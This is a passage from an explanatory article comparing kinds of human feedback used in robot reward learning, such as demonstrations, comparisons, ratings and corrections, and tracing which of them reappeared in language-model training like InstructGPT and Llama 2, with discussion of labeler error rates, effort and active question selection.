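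The error also distorts how the car combines sources. Suppose the passenger demonstrates drive 2, then prefers drive 1 to drive 2 in a comparison, for which β really is 5. With the right values of β, the car gives drive 1 a 49% probability of being the favorite and drive 2 a 1% probability. If the car assumes that β is 5 for both sources, the clumsy demonstration cancels out the careful comparison, and drives 1 and 2 each get a probability of 33%.

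Setting β too low does less harm than setting it too high. If β is really 5 but the car assumes 1, one demonstration of the favorite drive makes the car 48% sure of it instead of 98%. The car still considers that drive the most likely favorite, and four such demonstrations bring it to 95%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is always among the best explanations of their choices, however low the assumed β is. If the person does make mistakes, assuming a high β can nearly rule out the true reward. For example, if someone picks an option one unit worse than the best, that choice has a probability of at most 37% under the true reward when the assumed β is 1, and at most 0.005% when it is 10. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available.

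To estimate β, they gave people or simulated labelers a known reward and observed how well their feedback fitted it. In the simulations, a learner that used β estimated from 20 pieces of feedback did almost as well as one given the true β. In one test with several types, they set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for the off switch. A learner that assumed 1 throughout therefore overestimated β tenfold for demonstrations and underestimated it tenfold for comparisons. In this test, using the right values mattered especially when the learner chose what to ask. In another test, the default was too high for all three types, and demonstrations were the most reliable. The values used to interpret the answers had a significant effect in that test.

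The researchers also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The researchers estimated β for each reward from the other four. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved learning from demonstrations and didn't harm learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose between the two types. The study uses real human errors, but seven people working toward assigned goals are a weak basis for general claims, and the slippery controls guaranteed that demonstrations would be harder.

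In simulations, a well-chosen β helped with shortsighted labelers, but not with labelers who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. The student drivers erred mostly in one direction rather than at random, so lowering β would make a robot trust their demonstrations less, but the robot still wouldn't learn that they wanted more caution.

### How demanding people find each type

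Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), divide feedback into four groups and compared a simple example of each. They recruited online workers and analyzed data from 144 of them, half of whom taught a simulated spacecraft to land while the other half labeled photographs:

| Group | With the spacecraft | With the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Land it using four keys | Type a one-word caption |
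| Categorizing | Give one landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two landings | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a landing with a slider | Mark the parts of the photograph that best support a caption |

Each participant answered five questions of each kind, in varying order. Evaluating took the longest in both tasks, and participants rated it the most mentally demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use. With the spacecraft, choosing between two landings took longer than flying one or judging one, and participants were less confident in their choices. They also rated sorting as significantly more effortful than categorizing. These results go against the usual view that comparisons are the easiest feedback for people to give.

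Even so, ease didn't fully determine what people liked. With the spacecraft, they preferred showing, followed by sorting, categorizing and then evaluating. With the photographs, the order was categorizing, sorting, showing and evaluating.

Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load indirectly. During each question, participants had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slower reactions should mean that the main task took more of their attention. By this measure, flying the spacecraft was significantly more demanding than judging a landing, although participants' own ratings didn't show this. With the photographs, reactions were fastest during evaluating, the type people had called the hardest. The researchers suggest that the longer questions may have given people more chances to respond to the circle.

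The study has two gaps that matter for robots. Four keys are much easier to master than a robot arm with seven joints, so showing may be easy only with simple controls. Although corrections belong to the evaluating group, nobody in the study corrected anything, so the low ratings apply to marking the best part of something rather than to pushing an arm. The researchers also measured confidence rather than the quality of the answers, so we can't calculate a β for each group from their results.

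### From equal questions to equal time

Metz and colleagues, Larian and colleagues, and Ghosal and colleagues all gave each type the same number of queries. But a designer also has to account for the time each query takes, and ranking the types by bits per minute can give a different order. In the example with 100 drives, a demonstration at β = 5 provides 2.4 times as much information as a comparison. If it takes more than 2.4 times as long, the first minute is better spent on comparisons. At β = 1, a demonstration would have to take an eighth as long as a comparison to provide information at the same rate.

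For the error-free teacher, one demonstration was about as useful as 15 to 20 comparisons, so it would still be the better choice even if it took ten times as long as a comparison. That advantage depends on perfect demonstrations. With the simulated spacecraft, demonstrating was faster than sorting, so people who can fly it well might teach more per question and per minute by demonstrating. With a robot arm, both the time and the errors would probably count against demonstrations.

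Published timings also give a rough idea of how the six-type comparison would change if each type got the same labeling time. At the speeds White and colleagues measured with short clips, 10,000 ratings would take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19, so a labeler could make only about 6,200 comparisons in 12 hours. Having fewer comparisons might not change the results much, because Metz and colleagues found that comparisons worked relatively well with less data, while ratings and descriptions lost more. However, they warn that they drew the smaller sets from the full one without recalculating the rating bands or the groups of moments, which may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage.

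Studies with real labelers usually compare only two formats. Wilde and colleagues' participants found a slider harder to use than three buttons, and NVIDIA trained about equally good reward models from its annotators' ratings as from their preferences. To choose among more types, a learner could estimate β and the average answering time for each type from a short calibration session, then request the type it expects to give the most information per second. Ghosal and colleagues tested estimating β for each type, but left the time and mental effort each query takes to future work.

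## Which types reappeared in language-model training

Researchers have since collected all six types of feedback on language models, at least in some form. Whether the robotics methods themselves reappeared depends on what counts as reappearing. We could look for the same kind of answer from labelers, such as a ranking or an edit, for the same likelihood (the formula for how probable each answer is under a given reward function), or for documented influence, such as a language-model paper that cites the robotics work.

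Any of these can occur without the others. For example, two projects can collect identical rankings but fit them with different formulas. Two projects can also use the same formula without either having taken it from the other, because both took it from statistics.

| Type of feedback | Same kind of answer | Same likelihood | Documented influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About equal" answers and degrees of preference | Yes, with a few grades instead of a slider | For ties, in some later work. For degrees, no, since Llama 2 used a margin | No known citation |
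| Ratings | Yes | Mostly no. HelpSteer2 treated the labels as evenly spaced numbers | No known citation |
| Rankings | Yes | Partly. Choosing the best of four used the first factor of Plackett-Luce, but InstructGPT split rankings into pairs | For comparisons in general, but not for rankings |
| Feature questions | Partly. Annotators mark errors or score criteria, and rarely name the reason for a choice | No | A 2020 proposal to collect explanations |
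| Corrections | Yes, as edits to text | No. An edit usually becomes an ordinary preference pair or an example to imitate | The same 2020 proposal, which included edits |
| Language | Yes | No. The language model reads the critique directly | One citation of related work |

OpenAI's early projects used some of these formats to test models rather than train them. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate each response's quality from 1 to 7 and answer 11 yes/no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts, but they trained their reward model only on rankings.

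*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested whether its reward models preferred summaries that labelers had improved with small edits. The larger model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, these rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people, which showed that the model was biased toward long summaries.

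### What the papers cite

The use of plain comparisons can be traced from earlier reward learning to language models. Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) with the idea of asking labelers to pick the best response. OpenAI's later work on summaries and InstructGPT built on Ziegler and colleagues' work, and *Llama 2* describes its basic loss as consistent with InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, write that researchers originally developed RLHF to train simple simulated robots and to play Atari games. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 study and InstructGPT.

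Those robots existed only in simulation, and their rewards were neural networks. The other robotics tradition, which used hand-built features and carefully chosen questions, is almost absent from these papers. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues cite any of its studies, although several were available in 2019.

The clearest exception is *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which cites Jeon, Milli and Dragan's paper on reward-rational choice as one of four sources on feedback beyond binary comparisons. It then suggests that labelers could write demonstrations, edit outputs or explain their preferences. It also cites a robotics paper on "reward sketching" by Cabi and colleagues (2019), but for a finding both groups had made, that optimizing a learned reward too strongly can make the results worse, rather than for its feedback format.

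In their work on language feedback, Scheurer and colleagues cite *Inferring rewards from language in context*, by Lin, Fried, Klein and Dragan. Anca Dragan also co-wrote many of the robotics studies on comparisons, feature queries and physical corrections. Her involvement links the two fields, but it doesn't show that the language-model training method came from robotics.

The citation of Jeon and colleagues is also weak evidence, because it appears in a list of future directions. OpenAI's next project, InstructGPT, used rankings. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the suggestion that edits and critiques might be more efficient than comparisons, but they cited no robotics work.

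A missing citation doesn't prove independence, because researchers also pick up ideas from talks, colleagues and papers they don't cite. Bıyık, for example, thanks his supervisors and collaborators at Google Research for a perspective on preference learning outside robotics. Dates sometimes rule out influence. Myers and colleagues published their study of rankings in 2021, so it can't have been the source for Ziegler and colleagues, who asked for the best of four responses in 2019.

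The published record of companies' methods is also incomplete or hard to search. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use alignment data, describes Llama 2's four grades of preference but reports no related information in follow-up work. But Lambert's textbook reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

### Common ancestors

Most of the formulas shared by robotics and language-model training are older than either field. Researchers in both use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, but OpenAI's 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers don't cite Bradley and Terry. They treat the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other, or use the equivalent formula for four options. Other language-model papers, including *L3Ms* (2024), do cite the 1952 article.

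OpenAI's papers trace learning from human feedback to different origins. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* credits its reward modeling to learning to rank, a field that trains search engines to order results, partly from the links people click. The InstructGPT paper traces its method to work on simulated robots and Atari games. These accounts can both be right, because learning to rank concerns how to fit a score to comparisons, while the robot and Atari work concerns how to train a system against that score.

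The tie models are the best evidence that two groups can arrive at the same formula independently. Liu and colleagues apparently didn't know that Bıyık and colleagues had already used the same formula, and the two groups took it from different sources.

Psychologists used ratings even earlier. In 1932, Rensis Likert described a technique for measuring attitudes, which led to the familiar scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* cites him for its seven-point quality scale. Anyone who has filled in a questionnaire could think of asking for ratings, so their use in both fields is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

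The same problems also recur. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate text from 1 to 10, then dropped the ratings. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model improved and they adjusted to better text. Careless labelers could also pass the quality checks with simple strategies if most scores were 7 or 8. Li and colleagues later had similar concerns in the exoskeleton study but kept ratings.

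### One user or many labelers

In robotics, the learner usually keeps a probability distribution over one user's reward weights and updates it after each answer. InstructGPT's reward model instead gives each response a single score that doesn't depend on who is judging. Most comparisons had only one labeler, to keep costs down.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this pooling loses. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained each reward model on data from four of them. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of comparisons by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those by labelers in the group left out. Guessing gives 50%, so their advantage over chance was almost nine-tenths as large for the new labelers.

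This supports using one reward model for these labelers, but they were an unusually uniform group. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers and gave them all the same instructions. The general public's preferences probably vary more. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups.

The purpose also differs, because a household robot has to please its owner, while a company usually trains one chatbot for millions of people. A precise estimate of one labeler's taste would be of little use if that labeler never uses the product.

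Such a belief would also be hard to store. Bıyık and Sadigh approximated theirs with 1,000 sampled weight vectors, each only a few numbers long. InstructGPT's reward model has six billion parameters, so 1,000 versions of it would contain six trillion numbers. Christiano and colleagues had used a substitute that takes less storage, training several reward models on the same answers and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty.

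### Features that nobody designed

Language-model training still uses a weighted sum of features as the reward, but people no longer choose the features. Ziegler and colleagues started with a pretrained language model that turns a text into 1,280 numbers, and they computed the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them together with the network that produces the numbers.

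*Llama 2*'s reward models likewise start from the chat model, so that they have the same knowledge as the model whose answers they score. A reward model without some of that knowledge might give higher scores to made-up claims.

Feature questions changed a lot in language-model training, partly because people can't interpret the model's features. A passenger can say that the gap between cars decided a choice, but nobody can identify the 417th of 1,280 numbers as the reason. Researchers therefore ask about criteria that people understand. Meta, for example, trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

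### Why developers don't choose each question in turn

In the robotics studies, the learner often waits for an answer before it chooses the next question. In language-model projects, many labelers work at once. Ziegler and colleagues' software kept at least 1,000 questions queued for labelers while the model trained, so it couldn't have chosen each question based on the previous answer.

Even with this loose form of continuous collection, a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time the quality checks identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers had already entered training. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting large batches instead, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did so. Meta collected Llama 2's comparisons in weekly batches.

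Developers collect labels in batches, which explains why they don't choose questions one at a time, but not why they would stop selecting questions altogether. Bıyık and Sadigh had already shown how to select ten useful questions at once. Ziegler and colleagues point out that any existing method for choosing batches of training examples would also work for a reward model, because a reward model learns from labels like any other supervised model.

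Choosing which pairs to compare was still useful with large budgets. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons, with responses averaging 234 tokens (words or parts of words). If a token is about three-quarters of a word and annotators read 250 words a minute, reading both responses takes 1.4 minutes per comparison, or about 33,000 hours for the whole dataset. If choosing better pairs reduced the number of comparisons needed by a quarter, it would save more than 8,000 hours.

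A more plausible reason is that actively selecting comparisons helps less with large neural models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. If active selection made every comparison twice as informative, we would expect it to raise accuracy by only about 1.1%. These trends come from one task with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, so they don't rule out larger gains elsewhere.

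Selecting which pairs to ask about also had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Models may disagree because a question is too hard for anyone to answer reliably, and choosing questions by information gain avoids such questions only if the learner models the labeler's mistakes well.

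Developers still influence which questions people see. To make the pairs more diverse, Meta sampled the two responses to each prompt from different versions of its model and varied the randomness of the sampling. It also collected new comparisons with the latest model before each round of training, because a reward model becomes unreliable on kinds of text it hasn't seen. Meta chose which models to sample from but didn't estimate how much the reward model would learn from a particular pair.

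### Active selection today

Preference data is now commonly selected after people have labeled it. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which presents a series of reward models, chose and filtered labeled pairs, giving priority to those that would improve the model most. This removes inconsistent data and reduces training time, but it saves labelers no time.

Research on active questioning, which means choosing questions before anyone answers them, also continues, even though the best-known early projects relied mainly on large batches. Katkuri and colleagues describe work that extends the Plackett-Luce model to active questioning and to rankings for RLHF.

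### How reading affects the format

The cost of reading favors different formats for different texts. Ziegler and colleagues showed four responses to save reading, while Meta chose pairs to collect as many different prompts as possible. The lengths in *Llama 2*'s table of datasets suggest why both choices can make sense:

| | Average prompt | Average response | Reading for two responses | Reading for four |
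|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 336 tokens | 35 tokens | 406 tokens | 476 tokens |
| Meta's chat data | 31 tokens | 234 tokens | 500 tokens | 968 tokens |

Showing annotators four responses instead of two adds 17% to their reading for summaries and 94% for chat. (The chat figures leave out earlier turns of the conversation, which the annotator has already read.) When prompts are short and responses are long, a new prompt adds almost no reading. But OpenAI collected the summary data in this table as pairs, so reading isn't the only consideration.

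### When a program or a model gives the feedback

When a program can check an answer, such as a mathematical result, people do not need to compare two answers to find out which is correct, though they may still judge whether the explanation is clear. For open-ended tasks, language models now do much of the rating in research, which removes some of the reasons for preferring one feedback format over another.

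*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) has a model compare two responses on a single principle, ignoring their other qualities. People took significantly longer to make separate comparisons of this kind in Peng and colleagues' study, but a model needs only one more request for each extra criterion. Someone still has to decide how much each principle counts.

An AI rater doesn't get tired, as Katkuri and colleagues point out, so a designer who uses one has less reason to worry about how much information it gives per minute. Whether its standards match people's becomes more important, and a detailed answer from a rater with the wrong standards can be worse than a coarse answer from a person.

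Some human feedback now comes at an earlier stage, where it guides the automatic raters, as with the human critiques in *EnGRICH* and the reference answers that models use to write rubrics. Detailed formats such as critiques suit this purpose because one careful answer can influence many automatic ratings. None of these studies measures how many human labels companies still buy, so they can't show how far total demand has fallen.

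### Back into robotics

Methods from language-model training have also returned to robotics. Katkuri and colleagues cite RLHF's success as an inspiration and draw on Zhu and colleagues' theory of rankings, which InstructGPT had partly motivated. Yang and colleagues used a pretrained language model to interpret remarks about a robot arm. These studies mostly brought back pretrained models and training losses rather than new ways for people to give feedback.

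Newer studies of these feedback types don't always use active selection. Katkuri and colleagues chose images at random so that no method would have the advantage of better questions, though they note that earlier work on comparisons often got better results by choosing informative pairs. Other robotics work from 2026, such as *Asking Smarter Questions*, still directs people's attention to what the robot is uncertain about.

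Even when labels are easy to collect, the robot's time is still a constraint. Katkuri and colleagues worked in simulation but allowed only one new trajectory per training round, because returning a physical robot to exactly the same starting state is difficult and an untrained robot can be dangerous. A language model can generate another response to the same prompt in seconds, so developers rarely have to limit responses this way.
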